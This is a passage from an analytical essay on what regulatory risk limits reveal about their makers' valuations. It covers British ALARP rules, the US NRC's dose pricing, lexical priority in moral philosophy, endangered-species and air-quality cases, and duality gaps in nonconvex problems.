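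A ceiling with a valve is no longer a hard limit, because a large enough saving justifies exceeding it, but it gives much better evidence of its makers' valuation. Setting the penalty at $50 billion shows that they would accept more risk rather than impose a marginal cost above that amount. Most plain limits provide no such upper bound. The subsidy shows that they would pay at least $2 billion per disaster to go below the ceiling. The shadow price can be anywhere between these two figures, so it adds little to what the makers have already stated.

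The usefulness of the bounds depends on why they were set. A legislature may set a low penalty to protect an industry, and the penalty then shows what the legislature is willing to make that industry pay. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, also observe that regulators rarely use the more inventive pricing schemes economists have designed. For carbon, Gollier treats a price floor and ceiling as a second-best alternative to paying investors for the risk. Once the price reaches such a ceiling, emissions may exceed the budget.

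### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines a limit and a price in almost the opposite way. Its upper limit on risk stays fixed however expensive safety is, but operators must reduce risk well below that limit when doing so is cheap.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the levels for nuclear power. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. For workers, the upper level is 1 in 1,000. These are risks to one person, not probabilities of an accident. Between the upper and lower levels, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

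The phrase got its meaning from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has no formula for gross disproportion. Its rules of thumb go back to evidence it gave the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They allow costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

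HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Multiplying by these factors gives the most that an operator would normally have to pay to prevent one death:

| Who is at risk | Disproportion factor | Implied maximum per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The public, low risk | 2 | £4.5 million |
| Workers | up to 3 | up to £6.8 million |
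| The public, high risk | 10 | £22.6 million |

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life would be worth £9,283 in 2003 values. HSE thinks operators would have to spend at most about ten times the benefit, so it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000. The checklist also says that cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk or excuse an operator from following established good practice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignores whether a particular operator can afford a measure.

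To apply this scheme to the invented plant, suppose the same thousand neighbors would die in any disaster, so that each one's yearly risk equals the yearly probability of a disaster. If a life is valued at $10 million and the factor is ten, the operator must keep improving safety until the next step would cost more than $100 billion per disaster prevented, and the yearly probability of a disaster may never exceed 1 in 10,000.

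| Rule | Safety costs 100 times less | Safety costs what was expected | Safety costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Valuation of $10 billion per disaster | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ceiling with a $50 billion penalty and a $2 billion subsidy | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| British scheme | 1 in 316,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

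In the British row, the upper limit binds only when safety is very expensive. Its shadow price is then $1 trillion per disaster, but the operator isn't allowed to use cost as a reason for exceeding the limit, so that figure is weak evidence of anyone's valuation. In the other two cases, the duty to reduce risk determines the result, and the price comes from a stated value and factor. HSE publishes both, whereas economists had to infer the EPA's cut-off for asbestos from its decisions.

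The meaning of the factor is less clear. It could mean that HSE actually values preventing a death at up to ten times its official figure. It could also be a margin for error, although HSE seems to allow for error separately. Under its checklist, if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than a factor of three is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. The factor may instead express a view about fairness, that people who impose a risk should pay more to reduce it than a neutral comparison of costs and benefits would justify.

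HSE's factor rises with the risk. Preventing a death can justify five times as much spending among people at high risk as among people at low risk. Weitzman's criterion favors a limit when marginal damage rises steeply, and HSE's factors imply a valuation that rises steeply toward the upper level.

Practice may also differ from the published factors. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) complained that operators and regulators apply ALARP too cautiously and often neglect cost and delay. If so, the nuclear industry may be paying more per death prevented than the factors imply. The legal basis for the gross disproportion test is also disputed. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that in 2011 the UK's highest court criticized the test as an unjustified addition to the words of the statute.

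The figures could soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants the government rather than regulators to define how much risk is tolerable. The UK government has promised to apply nuclear safety standards proportionately, "including in relation to cost". ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) announced nine principles for applying ALARP and its environmental counterpart. An expert panel on tolerable risk will inform ONR's revised safety principles, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027.

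### Adequate protection and the price of a dose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also sets a limit and then applies a price beyond it, but it separates the two more sharply. The law requires the commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that it may not consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate. If a plant can reach that level in more than one way, cost can still influence the choice between them, which is pure cost-effectiveness analysis.

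Beyond adequate protection, the commission can generally order an improvement at an existing plant only if it would increase safety substantially and the benefit would justify the cost. To make that comparison, its staff use a price for radiation, which their 2022 guidance sets at $5,200 per person-rem (in 2014 dollars), up from $2,000 in the 1990s. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The staff calculated the $5,200 figure by multiplying a value of a statistical life of $9 million by an estimated 5.8 in 10,000 chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer, then rounding the result.

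If a new filter would spare the people around a plant 1,000 person-rem over its lifetime, the dose avoided is worth $5.2 million. Because there is no disproportion factor, a filter that cost twice that would need some other benefit to justify it, though a British operator might have to install it even without that benefit.

The $5,200 is a valuation in the full sense, because the commission's staff state it in advance and use it to accept some improvements and reject others. But it applies only to the harm that remains after adequate protection, which the commission has never defined as a single number. Even if an analyst calculated that the last step of adequate protection at a particular plant cost $50 million per life, that figure would not be a valuation. The commission would also have required the step at $5 million or $500 million, because the court's ruling removes cost from the decision.

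## Lexical priority: limits that no cost may override

US nuclear regulators are not allowed to consider cost when they decide what counts as adequate protection. If they follow that rule, they give protection lexical priority over money, which means that no saving can outweigh protection. The philosopher John Rawls took the term from the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

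Inferring a valuation from a limit assumes that the people who set the limit would trade cost against harm at some rate. People who give a limit lexical priority refuse the trade at every rate, so we can't infer from the cost of the limit how much they value avoiding the harm. It is hard to tell whether anyone treats a limit this way.

### How priority differs from a high price

Take a planner who compares designs for a plant by the yearly probability of a disaster, p, and the yearly cost, c. If safety has lexical priority for her, she prefers design 1 to design 2 when

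p₁ < p₂, or p₁ = p₂ and c₁ < c₂.

If safety has lexical priority over cost, cost matters only when choosing between equally safe designs. At the invented plant, where safety costs $100/p a year, a designer following this rule could never settle on a design, because there is always a safer and more expensive one. Rawls made the general point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an aim can come first only if people can fully satisfy it, because otherwise lower-ranked aims never affect the decision.

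A design can fully satisfy a hard limit. Suppose the planner ranks designs first by how far their disaster probability p exceeds the ceiling L, measured as max(0, p − L), and then by cost. All designs at or below the ceiling tie at zero, so she picks the cheapest of them. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, she spends $1 million a year, the same as a planner who values avoiding a disaster at $10 billion.

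The shadow price of her ceiling is still $10 billion per disaster, because it depends only on the cost curve. She would refuse to exceed the ceiling at any price, but others can still use the figure to see what her ceiling costs at the margin.

Lexical priority also differs from a very high price when the risks are tiny. A planner who values avoiding a disaster at $1 trillion would accept an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of one for anything over $1, while a planner already at a lexically prior ceiling on that risk would refuse even a billion dollars.

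Lexical priority also differs from an infinite price. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor who must choose between three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second 1%, and the third far less. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same expected loss, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The doctor then has no reason to prefer the safest drug. Smith avoids this by giving each outcome a list of numbers, with deaths in the first place and minor harms such as headaches in the second, and comparing the lists in dictionary order. The safest drug then ranks best, and a death still outweighs any number of headaches.

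Lexical priority describes how someone treats a limit once it exists. It doesn't explain why the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. A legislature could choose the number by weighing lives against money and then forbid its regulators to weigh them again. We might then be able to infer a valuation from the legislature's original choice, but not from the regulators' refusals.

### Why no single score can represent the ranking

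In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic ranking of two quantities that both vary continuously, such as risk and cost. Suppose some score, higher for better designs, always agreed with a planner who puts safety strictly first.

Suppose there are two designs at each level of risk, one costing $1 million and the other $2 million. The planner prefers the cheaper one, so its score is higher, leaving a gap between the two scores. She prefers both designs at any lower level of risk to both of the riskier ones, so the gap between the safer designs' scores lies entirely above the gap between the riskier designs' scores. Gaps for different levels of risk therefore never overlap.

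There is a fraction of whole numbers between any two different numbers, so choosing one from each gap would give every level of risk its own fraction. But there are more levels of risk than fractions, because all the fractions fit in a single endless list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 do not, so the score can't exist.

A planner with a valuation V can score each option as −(c + V × p). Under lexical priority, Debreu's result rules out this formula and every other scheme that reduces risk and cost to one number, even if the price of risk varies.

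The result depends on risk being continuous. If the planner counts only whole deaths, n, and measures cost, c, in millions of dollars, the score n + c/(1 + c) works, where lower is better. The cost term is always below 1, so no cost can outweigh one death. A similar score works for a limit that a design either meets or breaks. Agencies that round risks to two or three digits could therefore have such a score. But none of these scores contains a price at which the planner would accept another death or a broken limit.

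Standard decision theory excludes lexical rankings by assumption. As Martin Smith explains, its continuity axiom implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is a peaceful evening, B is a headache and C is a death, then some small chance of death must be as bad as the headache. People who accept lexical priority reject that conclusion, so using the axiom to argue against them would be circular.

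### Finite weights that imitate priority

Suppose a company must dispose of 100 tonnes of waste. A clean method costs $50 a tonne more than a dirty one, and each tonne handled the dirty way causes 0.001 cases of illness, so the clean method costs $50,000 per case avoided. A manager who gives health lexical priority uses the clean method for all 100 tonnes. A manager who values avoiding a case at $60,000 does the same, so an observer couldn't tell from their choices which manager gives health lexical priority.

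Sherali and Soyster showed in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that in bounded linear problems, some finite set of weights on the aims selects the same options as the strict ranking. Sugishita and Carvalho strengthen this result in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025). They combine the aims into one sum in which each aim counts N times as much as the next. In earlier methods, N depended on the amounts in the constraints, such as the amount of waste or capacity, but they prove that one value of N works for all such amounts. If the coefficients are whole numbers, it is enough for N to be three times the product of two numbers, one calculated from the coefficients of the constraints and the other from those of the aims.

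An observer could therefore watch the two managers for years as the amount of waste varied without learning which of them placed a finite value on avoiding a case. A change in the coefficients can reveal the difference. If the clean method's extra cost rises to $500 a tonne, avoiding a case costs $500,000, and the manager with a valuation of $60,000 switches to the dirty method while the other does not. This is the same test as asking whether the makers of a limit would have chosen differently at another cost. A large enough change in cost will always distinguish a finite weight from a true priority.

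When the curves are not straight, there may be no finite weight that reproduces lexical priority. Suppose that allowing h units of harm saves a company $√h million. A planner who gives avoiding harm lexical priority allows none. If she instead uses a weight of M million dollars per unit, she allows 1/(4M²) units, which is 0.25 when M is 1 and 0.0025 when M is 10, but never zero. The saving per unit of harm grows without limit as h approaches zero, so every finite weight is too low. But the invented plant's cost curve has a finite slope at the ceiling, so any penalty of at least $10 billion per disaster above the ceiling keeps the plant there, as shown in the discussion of exact penalties.

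Programmers deliberately use finite weights to enforce a strict priority. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) plans repair crews' routes, first to complete as much repair work as possible and then to keep routing costs low. The program multiplies the repair time by a large constant and combines it with the routing costs in one sum. The formula for the constant adds 1 at the end to make the order strict. The constant is just a number large enough that routing costs can never outweigh repair work, but someone who read only the code might take it for the value of an hour's repair work.

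### Reasons for refusing to trade

The best-known defense of such limits is Robert Nozick's account of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which distinguishes treating rights as a goal from treating them as side constraints on action. Someone whose goal was to minimize rights violations would frame one innocent person to prevent a riot in which a mob would kill five. A side constraint forbids framing that person, even to prevent worse violations by others.

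Nozick's reason was that people are separate. If one person suffers so that others may gain, no larger life contains both her loss and their gains. A valuation adds gains and losses across people, and Nozick denied that such a sum could justify what was done to her.

Rawls gave basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, priority over economic gains, so that a society could restrict a liberty only for the sake of liberty itself. He argued that people choosing principles for their society, without knowing their own place in it, would not risk their freedom of religion to become richer. But he applied this priority only once a society had reached reasonably favorable conditions, and before that it might accept less liberty to help reach them. He also regarded lexical rankings in general as useful approximations.

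These arguments fit some safety limits better than others. They fit well when a plant's owner saves money by exposing the neighbors to more danger, because the people who bear the risk are not the people who gain. Nozick had this situation in mind. The arguments are weaker when taxpayers buy safety for themselves. The money could also prevent deaths in other ways, so the cost of the limit includes lives. At a shadow price of $1 billion per life, moving some of the money to a program that saves a life for every $10 million would save a hundred people for each one lost. A defender of the limit can reply that imposing a risk on someone is worse than failing to rescue someone else. But that reply applies only if the decision-maker creates the danger, so it gives no reason to prefer a limit on one natural hazard to cheaper protection against another.

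### When the harm is only probable

Nearly every act has some chance of causing a terrible harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives lexical priority to avoiding such a harm has three options, all bad. His main example is the view that it is wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever good it would do.

If a rule against punishing the innocent forbids any chance of doing so, courts can never convict anyone. If it applies only when the defendant is certainly innocent, it almost never applies, since almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a threshold for the probability of innocence, above which no benefit can justify a conviction and below which a court may convict if the benefits are large enough.

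The third option is a ceiling like the ones in safety regulation, and its weakness is that risks add up. If each of 100 independent acts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 in 100. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 permits every one of these acts on its own and forbids all of them together.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the problem with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him, and nobody is sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose that killing him is absolutely wrong if he is innocent, and that the threshold for shooting him is a 5% chance of innocence. If the chance is 4%, shooting him is permissible. Now suppose two such skiers are on different slopes, each threatening ten people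 and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, whatever happens to the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%, so shooting both is forbidden.

Huemer objects that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, doing both should be permissible too. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases such as a bomb that becomes safe if someone cuts one of its two wires but explodes if they cut both.

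### What the threshold applies to

Huemer argues against the obvious remedy, applying the threshold to the total risk from a series of acts, because it would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials would take the total far above it. If the total included other people's acts, each conviction would make the next one harder to justify. If each person counted only her own acts, the standard of proof would depend on the jurors' earlier cases.

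The same choice greatly changes the shadow price. Suppose a country has 100 plants like the invented one, each with its own ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Together they spend $100 million a year, and the shadow price is $10 billion per disaster. If the ceiling instead applies to their combined risk, each plant must reduce its risk to about 1 in a million. Total spending rises to $10 billion a year, and the shadow price rises to $100 trillion per disaster. If the country then builds another 100 plants, the old ones must halve their risk, even though nothing about them has changed.

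Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by tying it to what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own chance of being shot while innocent. That chance is 4% however many other skiers there are, so shooting both is permissible. Applied to the plants, this approach limits the total risk to each neighbor. If the plants are far apart, nobody near them faces a risk above 1 in 10,000, so separate ceilings are enough. If they all surround one city, each resident faces a risk of about 1 in 100, so the plants need a shared ceiling.

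Huemer criticizes a version of this view with a wartime example, which assumes a rule that nobody may impose more than a 10% risk of violating any one person's rights. A soldier could end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He could also end it by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, which would kill a million innocent people. Each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule forbids the shooting but can permit the bombing.

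The example shows that a limit on individual risk can't be the only limit. A regulator could add a ceiling on the probability that any disaster happens, but the risks of separate plants would then add up again. Someone has to decide how many plants share that ceiling, and cost is a likely reason for the decision. A regulator who gives each plant its own ceiling because a shared one would cost a hundred times more has weighed cost against risk, even if she later refuses every request to exceed a plant's ceiling.

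Other philosophers let people ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and Martin Smith develops Lee-Stronach's approach. A short drive to buy painkillers for a friend has a tiny chance of killing someone. If that chance is below a threshold, the driver may ignore it, and the friend's headache is then reason enough to go.

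Smith then considers a pile of 10 million identical pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, with a threshold of 1 in 5 million. Handing over a pill seems permissible, since the chance of death is only 1 in 10 million. But if each pill counts as a separate possible outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold, and a person who ignored all of them would have nothing left to consider. Smith proposes ignoring an outcome when it would be abnormal, instead of when it is improbable.

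Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a procedure that closely resembles regulation under a ceiling. The decision-maker first rejects every act whose expected "duty value" is too low, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Like any other limit, the cutoff has a shadow price, which is the expected value gained by lowering it slightly. But a person who follows the procedure wouldn't accept that gain as a reason to lower it.

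Huemer would give up lexical priority. If an act that is sure to violate the constraint has a finite weight W against it, an act with probability p of violating it has weight p × W against it. Risks then add up without paradox, because a hundred acts at 1 in 10,000 weigh about as much as one act at 1 in 100. But W is the amount of good that would justify a sure violation, so this solution restores the valuation that the constraint was meant to exclude.

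### Constraints that give way

Threshold deontology is the view that a moral constraint holds until the cost of respecting it becomes great enough, so the threshold is an amount of cost rather than a probability. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror", and many people who think torture is wrong would make an exception to save a city.

Such a view includes a price, but you can't infer it from the limit's shadow price. Suppose the plant's regulator keeps the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 as long as it costs no more than $50 million a year. Above that, she drops the ceiling and applies her ordinary valuation of $10 billion per disaster.

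| Yearly cost of staying at the ceiling | Risk she accepts | Safety spending | Marginal cost per disaster prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $10 billion |
| $49 million | 1 in 10,000 | $49 million | $490 billion |
| $51 million | about 1 in 1,400 | about $7 million | $10 billion |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $10 billion |

Just below the threshold, she makes the plant pay $490 billion per disaster at the margin. When safety becomes 4% more expensive, she accepts seven times the risk. Critics of threshold deontology often complain that any particular threshold is arbitrary, and this jump shows why its location matters.

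Her real price is for keeping the constraint as a whole. At the threshold, staying at the ceiling costs about $43 million a year more than the plan she would otherwise follow, and prevents about 0.0006 disasters a year. That is roughly $71 billion per disaster prevented, or seven times her ordinary valuation. The difference may be the value she places on respecting the constraint, beyond the harm avoided. An observer could estimate it only by finding the point at which she gives way. A shadow price from a year in which she kept the ceiling could be anywhere from $10 billion to $500 billion.

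### The dam and the snail darter

The US Supreme Court came close to describing a lexical priority in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). The authority, a federal agency, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when biologists found that it would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardize an endangered species.

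Congress had already spent more than $100 million on the project, but the court stopped the dam by six votes to three. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost" and had treated the value of endangered species as incalculable, so judges had no authority to weigh the fish against the dam.

The cost of the ruling to protect the fish was the benefit a working dam would have provided, minus the money still needed to finish and run it. The $100 million is a poor measure of that cost because most of it could not be recovered whether or not the dam opened.

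Later in 1978, Congress amended the act to create a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project. At least five of its seven members had to agree that there was no reasonable alternative, and that the project's benefits clearly outweighed those of other courses of action that would protect the species. Agencies and courts still had to put the species first, but the committee could weigh it against the project's benefits.

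The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser and a member of the committee, said that the dam wasn't worth finishing even if one counted only the remaining costs. On his figures, even someone who thought the snail darter was worth nothing should have voted against the exemption, so the refusal isn't evidence of the fish's value.

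A few months later, Congress exempted the dam anyway, through an amendment to a spending bill, and the authority filled the reservoir. The priority bound the judges, who had no power to trade the protection for other benefits, but Congress could and did give it up for a project that its own committee had judged a waste of money.

### Air quality standards without cost

*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned national limits on ozone and fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set these limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Industry groups wanted the agency to consider the cost of compliance, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it may not.

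The ruling raises the problem of risk, because scientists had found no level of ozone or fine particles that was clearly harmless. A lower court had asked how the EPA could justify any limit above zero if it had to protect health and ignore cost. The Supreme Court answered that "requisite" means sufficient but no more than necessary, which leaves the agency to judge how much risk to health is acceptable. Justice Breyer wrote separately that the act doesn't require a world without risk, and that the agency has enough flexibility to avoid standards that would ruin industry.

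Breyer's remark suggests that an official who may not mention cost can still consider it, for instance by calling a risk acceptable because removing it would close factories. The EPA's earlier decisions on toxic air pollutants, which it was supposed to base on health alone, followed cost closely enough for economists to infer a price of about $15 million per cancer case. A law that gives health priority is therefore weak evidence that the officials who apply it do the same.

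The act also openly allows states to consider cost after the agency has set the limit. States write the plans for meeting the limit and may choose the cheapest mix of measures, which is cost-effectiveness analysis.

Cost can also affect when the agency changes a limit. In 2011 the EPA was about to tighten the ozone standard, then 75 parts per billion. President Obama asked it to withdraw the draft, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. The agency adopted a standard of 70 in 2015. During those four years, the shadow price of the old standard would have measured the cost of meeting a limit chosen in 2008. The president's request was the best evidence of how the government weighed cost against health in that period.

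## Nonconvexity: limits that no single price can reproduce

Officials who refuse to trade safety against money reveal no rate of exchange between them. Even officials who trade freely and know exactly what each option costs can choose a limit that no single price explains. This can happen when the options come in large lumps or the harm has a threshold, which violates the last of the six premises, that costs and harms are smooth and convex.

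A set of options is convex if any blend of two options is also available. Suppose one option costs $10 and causes 4 units of harm, and another costs $20 and causes 2 units. Convexity requires an option that causes 3 units and costs no more than $15. If this holds for every pair of options, the curve of least cost never rises above a straight line between two of its points, and each further unit of harm removed costs at least as much as the one before.

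Marginal reasoning needs convexity because it covers only small changes. In a convex problem, a planner who can't improve her choice with a small change can't improve it with a large one either. Similarly, a walker in fog who stops where the ground is level has reached the lowest point if the landscape is a single bowl. If it has several valleys, she may be in one of the higher ones or on top of a hill.

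### Three ways to run a factory

In an invented example, a factory can leave its pollution unchanged (option A), fit a filter (B) or replace its furnace (C). The table gives each option's yearly cost and harm, and the total cost if the factory also pays a charge for each unit of harm. Costs and charges are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Cost | Units of harm | Total at a charge of 0.4 | Total at 0.8 | Total at 1.2 |
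|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| B: fit a filter | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| C: replace the furnace | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under a limit of 5 units, the factory fits the filter because it is the cheaper of the two options that comply. If the factory instead faced a charge of λ per unit, its total cost would be 10λ for doing nothing (A), 6 + 5λ for fitting the filter (B) and 8 for replacing the furnace (C). The filter beats doing nothing only if λ is above 1.2, and it beats replacing the furnace only if λ is below 0.4. No charge meets both conditions, so no charge makes the filter the best choice. The factory does nothing if the charge is below 0.8 and replaces the furnace if it is above 0.8.

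The first half of the cleanup, from A to B, costs $1.2 million per unit of harm avoided, while the second half, from B to C, costs only $0.4 million. A constant valuation inferred from these steps would have to be at least $1.2 million and at most $0.4 million, which is impossible. For the New England electricity strategies, the later step cost more than the earlier one, so the same method gave a possible range of $667 to about $8,500 a ton.

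Engineers often have this problem when they design for two aims at once. A common technique is to give each aim a weight, find the design with the lowest weighted sum, and repeat the search with other weights. They hope to find the whole Pareto set, every design that can't do better on one aim without doing worse on the other. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) explain geometrically why the technique reaches all parts of the set only when the curve of such designs is convex.

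On a graph of cost against harm, each set of weights gives a straight line with a certain slope, and the best design is the last one the line touches as it moves down and to the left. The line between A and C passes through a cost of 4 at 5 units of harm. B has the same harm but a cost of 6, so it lies above that line, and a line with any of these slopes touches A or C last. The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* describes the alternative of minimizing one aim and putting limits on the others. An engineer might therefore use a hard limit to reach designs that no price can produce, without having any view about what the harm is worth.

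### The shadow price and the duality gap

If the regulator relaxes the factory's limit from 5 units to 5.1, the filter is still the cheapest way to comply, so the factory saves nothing and the shadow price is zero. If she tightens it to 4.9, the factory has to replace the furnace and pay another $2 million. The minimum cost of complying is a step function of the limit: $8 million below 5 units, $6 million from 5 up to 10, and zero at 10 or above. Its slope is zero everywhere except at 5 and 10, where it is undefined.

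Most real problems combine all-or-nothing choices with adjustable ones. Fallah, Ralphs and Boland (2023), in *On the Relationship Between the Value Function and the Efficient Frontier*, work out where the least-cost curve for such problems has a slope, and what replaces the slope where it doesn't. Suppose changing the filter more often could cut the harm by up to half a unit, at $0.1 million per unit. A limit of 4.8 would then have a shadow price of $0.1 million. That figure is correct, but it reflects only the cost of changing the filter more often, and having a filter at all cost twelve times as much per unit.

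Prices still provide a bound on what a limit must cost. Add λ(h − 5) to the cost of each option, where h is its harm. For any option that meets the limit, this term is zero or negative, so it can't raise the cost. The lowest total among all three options therefore can't be more than $6 million, the least cost of meeting the limit. The totals are:

A: 5λ, B: 6, C: 8 − 5λ.

The most informative bound comes from the λ that makes the lowest total as high as possible. This happens when 5λ equals 8 − 5λ, so λ is 0.8 and the bound is $4 million. The duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest cost under the limit and this bound, is $2 million. In a convex problem the gap is normally zero, and the λ that closes it is a shadow price. Everett's theorem still holds, so any option that a price selects is the cheapest for some limit, but prices select only A and C, which correspond to limits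 of 10 and 0.

Software that solves the problem using prices may report the 0.8, which is the average cost per unit, in millions of dollars, of going straight from A to C. This is not the regulator's valuation, because a planner who valued each unit at $0.8 million would be indifferent between A and C and would like B least.

### A valuation that rises with the harm

A planner can still have good reason to choose the filter if she doesn't value every unit of harm equally. Let V(h) be the loss she attaches to h units of harm. She chooses B if

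V(10) − V(5) ≥ 6 and V(5) − V(0) ≤ 2.

So avoiding the worst five units must be worth at least $6 million to her, and avoiding the other five at most $2 million. If the loss is 0.01h³, for instance, A causes a loss of $10 million and B a loss of $1.25 million. Adding the cost of each option gives totals of $10 million for A, $7.25 million for B and $8 million for C. If the loss is proportional to the square of harm, B can at best tie with the other two, which happens when V(h) = 0.08h² and all three options total $8 million.

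We can still infer something about the regulator's valuation from the limit, although no single price reproduces it. If she considered all three options and chose B for its balance of cost and harm, the upper five units matter to her at least three times as much as the lower five. This choice reveals more about the shape of her valuation than a limit on a convex cost curve would, but it doesn't reveal her marginal valuation at 5 units.

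Such a valuation is hard to defend for some harms. If the units are deaths, it implies that the tenth death is much worse than the first. If they are chances in 10,000 of a disaster, it conflicts with the usual calculation of expected loss, which counts every chance in 10,000 equally. A planner who uses that calculation and counts each dollar of cost equally would never choose the filter. She could choose it if she thought higher risks deserved extra weight, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does when it allows a larger disproportion between costs and benefits for people at high risk.

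A fixed budget could also explain the choice of B. A planner with $7 million to spend can't afford the furnace, however much she values avoiding harm.

### Tossing a coin

The other way to close the gap is to choose at random. If the factory tosses a coin to decide between doing nothing and replacing the furnace, its expected cost is $4 million and its expected harm is 5 units. It meets the limit on average, and its expected cost equals the bound.

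With many factories, a coin toss is unnecessary because different factories can take different actions. Suppose 100 identical factories share a limit of 500 units. Fitting filters at all of them costs $600 million, while replacing the furnaces at 50 and doing nothing at the other 50 causes the same total harm for $400 million. With 101 factories and a limit of 505 units, the cheapest plan adds one filter, for a total of $406 million, while the lower bound is $404 million. The gap is still $2 million, but that is only about 0.5% of the total. A charge of about $0.8 million per unit is then a good guide to the cost of a shared limit, even though it is useless for a single factory.

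This works only if less harm in one place can make up for more harm in another. Half the neighborhoods would live with 10 units of pollution and the other half with none. A shared limit on a gas that spreads around the world allows that, but a limit that protects each neighborhood does not.

A coin toss is even harder to accept when there is only one factory, because half the time it causes 10 units of harm, twice the limit. If more than 5 units would poison the town's only reservoir, an average of 5 does not protect the town, and a rule against a one-off catastrophe may forbid the coin toss.

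If the units are chances in 10,000 of a disaster, the coin toss has a subtler problem. Before the toss, the overall probability of a disaster is 5 in 10,000, so the plan meets the ceiling. After an unlucky toss, the factory runs at a known risk of 10 in 10,000. The regulator has to say whether her ceiling applies to the plan or to the factory after the toss. If it applies to the factory, she gives up an expected saving of $2 million.

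### Prices for things that come whole

Filters, furnaces and many other safety measures, such as a second runway or a sea wall, are indivisible. In *Integer programming and pricing*, Gomory and Baumol (1960) examined what prices mean when scarce resources come only in whole units.

Ralph Gomory's method for solving such problems first allows fractions, then adds conditions that rule out fractional blends without ruling out any real option. A limit of 5 leaves room for at most half of option A, so the only whole number of A that fits is zero. The method can therefore add the condition "no A", after which B is the cheapest choice. That condition has its own price, because allowing a small fraction of A in a blend would save $40,000 per hundredth. Gomory and Baumol computed prices for the real resources and activities by dividing the prices of the added conditions among them.

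Gomory and Baumol's method sometimes puts a price on free goods, meaning goods that people don't fully use. Klevorick and Alcaly (1966), in *A Note on the Dual Prices of Integer Programs*, proposed a correction but showed that even this might not be entirely satisfactory. Williams (1997), in *Integer programming and pricing revisited*, argues that a later method by Václav Chvátal generalizes Gomory and Baumol's and repairs some of its faults.

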